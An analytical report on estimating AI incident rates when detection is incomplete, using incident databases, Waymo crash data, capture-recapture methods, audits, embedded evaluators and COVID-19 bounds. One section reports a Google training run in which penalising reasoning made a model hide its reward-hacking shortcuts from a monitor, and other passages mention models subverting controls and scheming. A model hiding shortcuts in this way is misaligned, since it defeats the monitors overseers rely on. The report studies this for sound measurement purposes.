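Database entries and conversations are different units, so dividing 2 entries by 2.4 million conversations does not give a detection rate. An entry usually concerns a death, a lawsuit or a press story, and one person may have had hundreds of harmful conversations before any of these. The changes over time still show what an analyst would have concluded from the entries alone.

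Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold while exposure tripled, so entries per conversation at risk doubled, as in the running example. An analyst who assumed constant detection would conclude that the danger per conversation had also doubled. One who allowed detection to change by up to a factor of two in either direction would conclude that the danger had changed by a factor of between 1 and 4. The separate estimate, a factor of 0.57, lies outside that range. Both sets of figures can be right only if the number of entries per harmful conversation rose by a factor of 3.6. For the OECD monitor's raw matches, that factor is 5.8.

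Much of that increase came from a change in what the databases contained. All 12 entries for 2025 matched the question, but three reported safety tests and another three were composite stories about a general pattern, including one about OpenAI's statement on users with suicidal thoughts. Two of the composites raised the assessed number of harms from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. If we count only individual cases, the number of cases triples in both databases, in line with exposure, and cases per harmful conversation rise by a factor of 1.8.

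Chance could explain that smaller factor. If cases per harmful conversation had stayed constant, each of the eight individual cases in the AI Incident Database would have had a 62.5 percent probability of falling in 2025, and there would have been a 37 percent chance of six or more falling in that year. Press attention and lawsuits may well have raised the detection rate, and a larger share of harmful conversations may have ended in serious injury, but eight cases are too few to distinguish these explanations from chance. Cleaning the entries reduced the conflict with the separate estimate more than any plausible adjustment of d would have.

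### When a penalty changes what a monitor can see

The detection rate can also change because somebody acts on the measurement. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor that reads nothing else can catch only the shortcuts that the model mentions.

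Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that were silent rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent at the end.

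These last two figures are shares of all shortcuts, not of all tasks. A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would therefore have had a detection rate of 0.888 at the start and 0.636 at the end. To find the change in the true number, an analyst also needs a count, and the answer differs depending on which of the other two figures they use.

| Assumption | All shortcuts | Mentioned shortcuts | Silent shortcuts |
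|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned shortcuts fell in step with the terms | −46% | −61% | +77% |
| All shortcuts rose in step with the solution features | +26% | −10% | +310% |

The first row takes the remaining 39 percent of mentioned shortcuts and corrects for detection, 0.39 × 0.888/0.636 = 0.54. The second row starts from 1.26 and splits it by the final shares. The second assumption seems better, because a model can mention the same number of shortcuts in fewer or blander words, whereas the penalty on the reasoning gave it no direct incentive to disguise its solutions. Solution features are still only an indirect sign of a shortcut. The number of silent shortcuts rose on either assumption, and would have risen on any assumption in which the total fell by less than 69 percent.

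An analyst who counted the terms and assumed constant detection would have reported a 61 percent fall in shortcuts when they had probably become more common. Allowing for a halved detection rate would still have shown a fall, since 0.39 × 2 = 0.78. If the solution features are the better guide, the number of terms per shortcut dropped to 0.39/1.26, or about a third, of its earlier value.

In a similar Google run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The example illustrates why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Penalties may affect companies' incident reports in a similar way. If a regulator starts to fine companies for each incident they report, a fall in reports could mean fewer incidents, less reporting or both. The assumption of a constant detection rate is therefore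 weakest when the regulator is judging whether the policy worked.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

The same algebra applies to two systems, with λ₁ and d₁ for one and λ₂ and d₂ for the other. Equal detection is less plausible in this case because the two records often come from different institutions. Comparing two periods at one company is easier. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell. The same company reported in both periods, so the fall is credible as long as the reporting rules and the company's reporting practice did not change.

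Human drivers have no comparable duty to report every collision. According to DoNews' *Waymo自动驾驶出租车事故率较人类司机低95%* (2026), a machine-written news item, about 60 percent of damage-causing human crashes are missing from police records. This is a weak source for an important number, so the implied reporting probability of 0.4 is better treated as the low end of a range than as an estimate. Injury crashes are presumably missing less often.

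A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The table shows the reduction recomputed for several recording rates, assuming both figures are raw counts.

| Share of human crashes recorded | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction if Waymo reports all its crashes | Reduction if Waymo reports 80 percent |
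|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.06 | 68% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5.08 | 75% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 6.77 | 81% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 10.15 | 87% | 84% |

The recording rates affect the size of Waymo's advantage but have little effect on its direction. Waymo would be as dangerous as human drivers only if its crashes were less than a third as likely to be recorded as theirs. Even without a range for the recording rates, an analyst who can assume that Waymo's crashes are at least as likely to be recorded as human drivers' crashes can conclude that the true reduction is at least 68 percent.

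Chance adds less uncertainty here than in most AI records. The study covered roughly 50 million miles, which implies about 64 Waymo crashes. The 95 percent interval for that count gives a reduction of 60 to 76 percent before any correction for reporting.

All of this depends on how the 4.06 was calculated, which an analyst must establish before correcting anything. Suppose it was scaled up to allow for unrecorded crashes, on the assumption that police record 40 percent of all crashes. The recorded rate would then be 1.62, and if police in fact record 80 percent, the true human rate would be 2.03 and Waymo's advantage only 37 percent. If the study instead counted only crashes of a kind that police record on both sides, the two detection rates would be similar and no correction would be needed.

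Waymo's own comparison shows how much such choices may matter. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's figure of 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles. An 82 percent reduction implies about 185 such crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers, or 3.8 per million miles for the humans. That is almost the same as the 4.06 crashes per million miles in the insurers' study. Most crashes injure nobody, so the two comparisons must differ in the crashes they count, the roads they cover or their allowance for missing reports. Such differences can make even a nearly complete record hard to compare with another. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data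 on human drivers.

Comparing only serious crashes reduces the problem, since few of them go unrecorded for either kind of driver. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports Waymo's figure of a 95 percent reduction. If police missed a tenth of serious crashes by human drivers, correcting for this would raise the reduction only to 95.5 percent. But serious crashes are rare, so chance affects the comparison more.

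An analyst comparing two AI models or agents often cannot say which has the higher detection rate. One developer may keep detailed logs and publish its failures while another does neither, much as NHTSA warned about manufacturers with different amounts of vehicle data. If the more open developer also has fewer reports per hour of use, its system is safer, because correcting for detection can only widen the gap. If it has more, the analyst can call its system riskier only when the ratio of reports per hour exceeds the largest plausible ratio of the two detection rates. If each rate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5, that largest ratio is ten, so the more open developer would need more than ten times as many reports per hour.

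## Evidence that narrows the detection range

In the running example, the detection rate d lies between 0.05 and 0.5, and after three reports the highest posterior mean is 25 times the lowest. An analyst who wants a narrower interval can wait for more use of the system or look for evidence about d.

| Change | Lowest mean | Highest mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 0.67 | 25 |
| Lowest detection rate raised to 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.19 | 7.1 |
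| Highest detection rate lowered to 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.67 | 19 |
| Ten times the exposure and reports | 0.052 | 0.61 | 11.8 |
| Ten times the exposure, and lowest rate raised to 0.2 | 0.052 | 0.15 | 3.0 |

Evidence that at least one in five incidents is recorded reduces the spread in the risk estimate more than another 900 million hours of use would. With that evidence, the spread falls towards 2.5 rather than 10 as exposure grows.

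The second and third changes both cut the detection range by a factor of four, but lowering the top of the range barely helps. The highest mean depends almost entirely on the lowest detection rate, and the lowest mean comes from the expert with b = 100, whose prior outweighs the record in any case. An analyst should therefore look first for evidence that rules out the lowest detection rates.

### Incidents on two lists

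Suppose database A holds 100 incidents, database B holds 80, and 40 incidents are in both. If being in one database makes an incident no more or less likely to be in the other, B's 80 incidents are a fair sample of all incidents. A's detection rate is then about 40/80 = 0.5, and the total number of incidents is about 100/0.5 = 200. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked animals in the next.

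The two databases together hold 140 different incidents, 60 of them only in A and 40 only in B. If the databases record incidents independently, another 60 are in neither, so the combined detection rate is 140/200 = 0.70.

To allow for dependence, let ω be the odds that an incident in A is also in B, divided by the odds that an incident missing from A is in B. Then

incidents in neither = ω × (only in A × only in B)/(in both) = ω × 60 × 40/40 = 60ω

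| Odds ratio ω | Incidents in neither | Total | Combined detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independence) | 60 | 200 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 120 | 260 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 300 | 440 | 0.32 |
| 31 | 1,860 | 2,000 | 0.07 |

An analyst cannot estimate ω from the two lists alone, because it depends on the number of incidents missing from both. If the analyst can defend a range of 1 to 5 for ω, the estimated total is between 200 and 440. Chance adds less uncertainty. Under independence, an approximate 95 percent interval for the total runs from 175 to 245. Matching errors can also raise the estimate under independence, from 200 to 267 if the analyst recognised only 30 of the 40 shared incidents. Such errors are easy to make when one database treats a scandal as a single incident and another splits it into several.

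An odds ratio of 5 may be far too low for databases that rely on the news, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose 2,000 incidents happened and 200 reached the press. A picked up half of those 200 and B independently picked up 40 percent. The lists then hold 100 and 80 incidents, with 40 in common, as before. Assuming the lists are independent gives an estimate of 200, the number of incidents that reached the press, and misses the other 1,800.

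This is roughly how the main AI databases work, because they depend mostly on the press. An incident must be noticed, attributed, recorded and disclosed before it can enter any of them, so their overlap can help estimate only the later stages. In the invented table of stages, the range for capture by the database was 0.7 to 0.9. Even if an overlap study fixed that rate exactly, the spread of the detection range would fall only from a factor of 10.7 to a factor of 8.3. A third news-based list would not help much, since it would depend on the same press.

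The method works better with lists that incidents reach by different routes, such as a press database and a set of user complaints. Two comparisons of AI records come close to this, though they were made for other purposes. In the first, the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the scheming-related incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X. By the logic above, that fraction estimates the database's detection rate for such behaviour. The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because viral posts attract both journalists and people who submit incidents to the database. However, the database covers only harms and near harms, so many of the posts may describe events outside its scope. In the second comparison, by Allmendinger and colleagues, the figure of 1.7 percent estimates the detection rate of companies' securities filings. Estimating the public databases'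 detection rate would require checking how many of the incidents in the filings also appear in the databases.

### Repeat reports of one incident

A single list of incidents can also help estimate how many are missing from it, if it keeps repeat reports. Few incidents are likely to have gone unreported if most of those listed have several independent reports, but many were probably missed if nearly all have exactly one.

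Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used this idea to study how residents of New York and Chicago report problems such as fallen trees. In their model, each problem stays open for some time, and reports about it arrive at a steady average rate until the city deals with it. The number of reports then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is m reports per incident, the share of incidents with no report is exp(−m), and the detection rate is

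d = 1 − exp(−m)

If incidents receive an average of m = 1.5 reports each, the share without a report is exp(−1.5) = 0.22. This average includes unreported incidents, which the analyst doesn't see. The reported incidents average 1.5/0.78 = 1.93 reports each. An analyst who mistook 1.93 for m would conclude that only 15 percent of incidents go unreported.

Liu and colleagues face a further difficulty, because the city does not know when a tree fell. They therefore start the clock at the first report, which shows that the problem exists, and count only the reports after it. The count stops when the city inspects the problem, or after a fixed period such as 100 days. The estimated reporting rate is

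number of later reports / total time watched

Suppose 200 problems are each watched for ten days after their first report and receive 150 more reports in total. The rate is 150/2,000 = 0.075 reports per problem per day, so the first report arrives on average about 13 days after a problem begins. Problems that stay open for 20 days receive an average of 0.075 × 20 = 1.5 reports, and 22 percent of them receive none. Liu and colleagues prove that the time at which counting stops may depend on the reports so far, as when the city inspects a tree sooner because many people have reported it. But some stopping points are invalid. An analyst who always stopped just before the second report would count zero, whatever the true rate.

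Researchers used repeat reports of the same incident to estimate reporting rates, applying the method to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 in Chicago. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported similar problems about three times as fast as residents of Queens, and people reported hazardous problems faster than harmless ones. The team also checked the method against storms, when the time of the damage is roughly known. The analysis used only the reports and the city's records of its responses, with no outside estimate of how many trees had fallen. The paper proves that without the repeat reports, the rate of incidents could not be separated from the rate of reporting using the same data.

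One condition for applying this method to AI is that incidents of the same type should be about equally likely to attract reports. Suppose half of all incidents attract three reports on average and the other half can never attract any. The reported incidents then average 3.2 reports each, from which the method gives an estimate that 5 percent of incidents go unreported, when the true share is 52 percent. Many people can see a fallen tree that blocks a street, but a harmful conversation with a chatbot usually has one witness. If that person stays silent, nobody else can report it, so repeat reports about public failures can't be used to estimate how many private ones go unreported.

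The other condition is that reports must be independent. Liu and colleagues used anonymised identifiers to remove repeat reports by the same caller. News stories violate this condition more severely because outlets copy each other's stories. If every article after the first is a copy, the number of articles measures how much the story interested editors and doesn't help estimate how many incidents got no coverage.

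The 895 credible posts on X about 698 incidents average 1.28 per incident. Treating the posts as independent gives m = 0.52 and a detection rate of about 0.40. But 112 of them concern one case, the deleted emails. Without that case, the average is 1.12, m is 0.24 and the detection rate is 0.21. Neither figure is usable, because removing one popular story cuts the estimated detection rate by about half.

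The method is more likely to work for complaints that users send privately to a company about a fault they all encounter, such as a wrong answer that a system gives to everyone who asks the same question. These users rarely know of one another, so their complaints are nearly independent.

### Audits of company logs

Company logs include uses that nobody complained about. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, regard partnerships that give researchers access to companies' audit data as the most direct way to learn how much use the incidents arose from. They also recommend logging near misses, which are failures caught before they did harm. They note that aviation has a mature system for collecting such reports, while the systems in health-care AI and content moderation are less standardised.

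The simplest audit is a review of randomly chosen logs, which estimates the incident rate without using d. This works for common failures. If 8 percent of a chatbot's responses to users in crisis are undesirable, a random sample of 1,000 such responses will give the rate to within about two percentage points. But the incidents in the running example are too rare for this method. At 0.06 incidents per million hours, auditors would have to read about 170 million hours of logs to expect to find ten, and the system has been in use for only 100 million hours.

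Auditors looking for rare incidents therefore have to start with the cases that the company's monitors and complaint desks have flagged. Suppose they confirm 12 incidents this way, including the three in the public record. The share that reached the public record is 3/12 = 0.25, but the exact 95 percent interval for so small a sample runs from 0.05 to 0.57, so the audit doesn't narrow the range for d.

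The company's incident log is much more useful as a new record. If the company's own detection rate is between 0.5 and 0.9, updating on the 12 logged incidents gives posterior means from 13/190 = 0.068 to 13/51 = 0.25 per million hours. The highest mean is 3.7 times the lowest, instead of 25 times. The analyst still needs a detection range, but it now describes a process that auditors can examine and test. They could feed staged incidents into the company's monitoring. If it caught 16 of 20, the exact interval for its detection rate would be 0.56 to 0.94, though real incidents may be harder to detect than staged ones.

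A larger audit could help with systems whose logs nobody outside can see. If auditors confirmed 100 incidents across several products and found 30 of them in public databases, the interval for d would be 0.21 to 0.40, which would raise the low end of the range above 0.2. This estimate would apply to the excluded systems only if their incidents become public in the same way as those of the audited systems. Incidents that a company notices are probably also the ones that outsiders notice, so the share found in public databases is likely to be higher for audited incidents than for incidents in general. That error would make the low end of the range too high and the upper bound on the incident rate too low.

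Even complete access to one company's logs leaves gaps. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident may be spread among the developer, cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on a model. A developer may see its model's answer without learning that a customer's software acted on it.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. The pledge, quoted in SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), lists "report incidents" among the evaluators' tasks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has begun to receive this access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic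 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have described their terms.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
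| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |
| Material | Training, evaluations and internal deployment, within a set scope | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts of training and evaluation runs, safety documents |
| Stated right to disclose | May explain the conditions and limits of its work | Controls its report, subject to redactions, and may publish nothing about internal-only models |

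Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce does not have access comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The listed material does not include records of customers' use, so the pilot is not set up to count incidents among the public. It could show how often OpenAI's evaluations miss a behaviour that appears in the transcripts, which would be evidence about the sensitivity of those evaluations.

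Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closer to providing a detection rate. Two of its four questions are whether models subvert controls during internal deployment and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. If the team found cases in the internal records and checked how many OpenAI's monitors had already flagged, it could estimate the chance that an incident is noticed. The estimate would apply to one kind of behaviour in models used by OpenAI's own staff, who probably watch them more closely than customers do.

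METR's position at Anthropic looks the most promising of the three on paper, because its access is broader and Amodei's pledge mentions incidents. To produce a detection rate for the public record, METR would have to publish how many incidents of a given kind the company knows about and how many of those were already public. An incident rate would also require the amount of use, which a company may treat as commercially sensitive. The two incident counts reveal little about the business, so redacting them would be harder to justify. METR addressed a related problem in July 2026, when it outlined the questions an outside investigation should answer after an AI agent acts against human intent, and the access this might require.

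Critics doubt that these arrangements will go far enough. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and only powers that Anthropic could revoke. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers say that OpenAI's programme falls far short of the access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme does not meet the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to invite them without being forced to.

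For estimating d, limits on what evaluators can examine are a more immediate obstacle than any lack of independence. Others can check a biased auditor's published count if the method is published too, but even an independent auditor cannot count incidents in logs it is not allowed to read. Transluce has promised to report which requests OpenAI granted or declined, which will help readers tell whether evaluators looked for incidents and found none or were not allowed to look.

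### Bounds from a weak assumption

Sometimes nobody can measure how many cases went undetected, but everyone can agree on an assumption about them. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) calculated how much such an assumption narrows the range of possible infection rates for the first weeks of the pandemic, when few people had been tested.

Let t be the share of the population tested so far and y the share of tests that were positive. Manski and Molinari assumed that positive results were always right but that some negative ones were wrong. Let w be the share of people with a negative result who had in fact been infected, and u the share of untested people who had been infected. Then

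infection rate = ty + t(1 − y)w + (1 − t)u

The lowest values of w and u give the lower bound on the infection rate, and the highest values give the upper bound. Manski and Molinari used medical evidence to put w between 0.1 and 0.4. Uncertainty about u mattered far more because so few people had been tested. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested 0.5 percent of its population, New York 1.7 percent and Italy 1.2 percent. If u could be anything from 0 to 1, the interval for the infection rate was at least 0.995 wide in Illinois, 0.983 in New York and 0.988 in Italy. Even perfectly accurate tests would have narrowed these intervals very little.

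But doctors were mostly testing people with symptoms or with a known contact. It was therefore safe to assume that tested people were at least as likely to be infected as untested people, which means

u ≤ y + (1 − y)w

The upper bound on the infection rate then becomes y + 0.4(1 − y), where y is the share of tests that are positive. In Illinois, 19.5 percent of tests were positive, so the upper bound is 0.195 + 0.4 × 0.805 = 0.517.

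| | Illinois | New York | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share tested | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Share of tests positive | 0.195 | 0.408 | 0.184 |
| Infection rate, Manski and Molinari | 0.001 to 0.517 | 0.008 to 0.645 | 0.003 to 0.510 |

These intervals are still about half as wide as the whole range from 0 to 1, but they helped answer other questions. Italy's recorded deaths implied that at most 8.6 percent of infected people died, compared with 12.5 percent of confirmed cases. Without adding an assumption, Manski and Molinari also raised some lower bounds slightly by using the fact that the share of people who have ever been infected cannot fall over time. They declined to add stronger assumptions merely to narrow the intervals, and called for random testing instead.

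In *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, Stoye (2021) kept the assumption about who gets tested but objected to the range for w. Because the calculation allows w to be as high as 0.4, the upper bound on the infection rate can never fall below 0.4, even if every test in the country comes back negative. The range also implied, implausibly, that on 16 March, when 9.2 percent of tests in Illinois were positive, the tests detected only 20 to 50 percent of infections among the people tested.

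Stoye instead began with the sensitivity s of the tests, which medical studies measure directly. Those studies supported a range from 0.7 to 0.95. The infection rate among tested people is y/s, so the upper bound for the whole population becomes y/0.7. For Illinois on 16 March, this bound is 0.13 instead of 0.46.

He also made it possible to assume more about how well testing was targeted. Let κ be the odds of getting tested for an infected person divided by the odds for an uninfected one. The assumption of Manski and Molinari corresponds to κ ≥ 1. With a larger minimum for κ, the upper bound on the infection rate is

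(y/s) × [s + (κ − 1)t(s − y)]/[κ(s − y) + y]

where s takes its lowest value, 0.7, and κ its minimum. When few people have been tested, this amounts to dividing the odds of infection among the tested by κ.

| Upper bound on 6 April 2020 | Illinois | New York | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Molinari | 0.517 | 0.645 | 0.510 |
| Stoye, κ at least 1 | 0.279 | 0.583 | 0.263 |
| Stoye, κ at least 3 | 0.115 | 0.322 | 0.108 |

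The improvement in the second row does not depend on less credible assumptions, and Stoye argues that his are, if anything, easier to believe. By late April his bounds put Italy's death rate among the infected at 0.26 percent or more, well above that of influenza, while some commentators were suggesting that the two were similar. The earlier bounds were consistent with a rate of 0.10 percent. The bounds in the third row are only as reliable as the judgement they require about how strongly testing favoured the infected.

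### Which assumptions suit AI incidents

The closest parallel to targeted testing is a company's review of the conversations its filters flag. In an invented example, human reviewers read 0.5 percent of conversations and find harm in 2 percent of those. Without any assumption about the rest, the share of all conversations that are harmful could be anywhere from 0.01 percent to nearly 100 percent. If flagged conversations are at least as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones, and reviewers recognise at least 70 percent of the harm they read, the upper bound falls to 2/0.7 = 2.9 percent. If the filter also makes the odds of review at least ten times as high for a harmful conversation as for a harmless one, the upper bound falls to about 0.3 percent.

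The first assumption is highly credible for harms that the filter was built to find, such as instructions for making a weapon, but not for harms that develop over months without any single alarming message. It is weakest where a system's behaviour depends on the monitoring. If training has penalised a model for mentioning its shortcuts, the conversations that look cleanest may contain the most shortcuts, and κ could be below 1. The upper bound would then be wrong, and the error would not be visible in the results from either the filter or the reviewers.

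More severe incidents are also plausibly more likely to be recorded. If at least 5 percent of all incidents reach the record, an analyst can usually assume that at least 5 percent of the fatal ones do. This lets the analyst apply a lower limit from a large category to a small one within it that has no separate evidence, although it does not narrow the range. The reverse would be unsafe, since a high detection rate for deaths is little evidence of a high rate for minor injuries.

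The total number of incidents to date logically cannot fall, so a lower bound that auditors established for it last year still applies this year. There is no similar guarantee that the detection rate never falls, because companies can respond to fines or bad publicity by disclosing less.

Selection probably biases voluntary audits in the opposite direction from COVID-19 testing. Doctors tested the people most likely to be ill, so the rate among the tested was a ceiling for everyone else. Companies that invite outside evaluators are probably more careful than others. If so, their incident rate is a floor for the rest of the industry, and an analyst who used it as a ceiling would wrongly reassure the public about companies that nobody had inspected.
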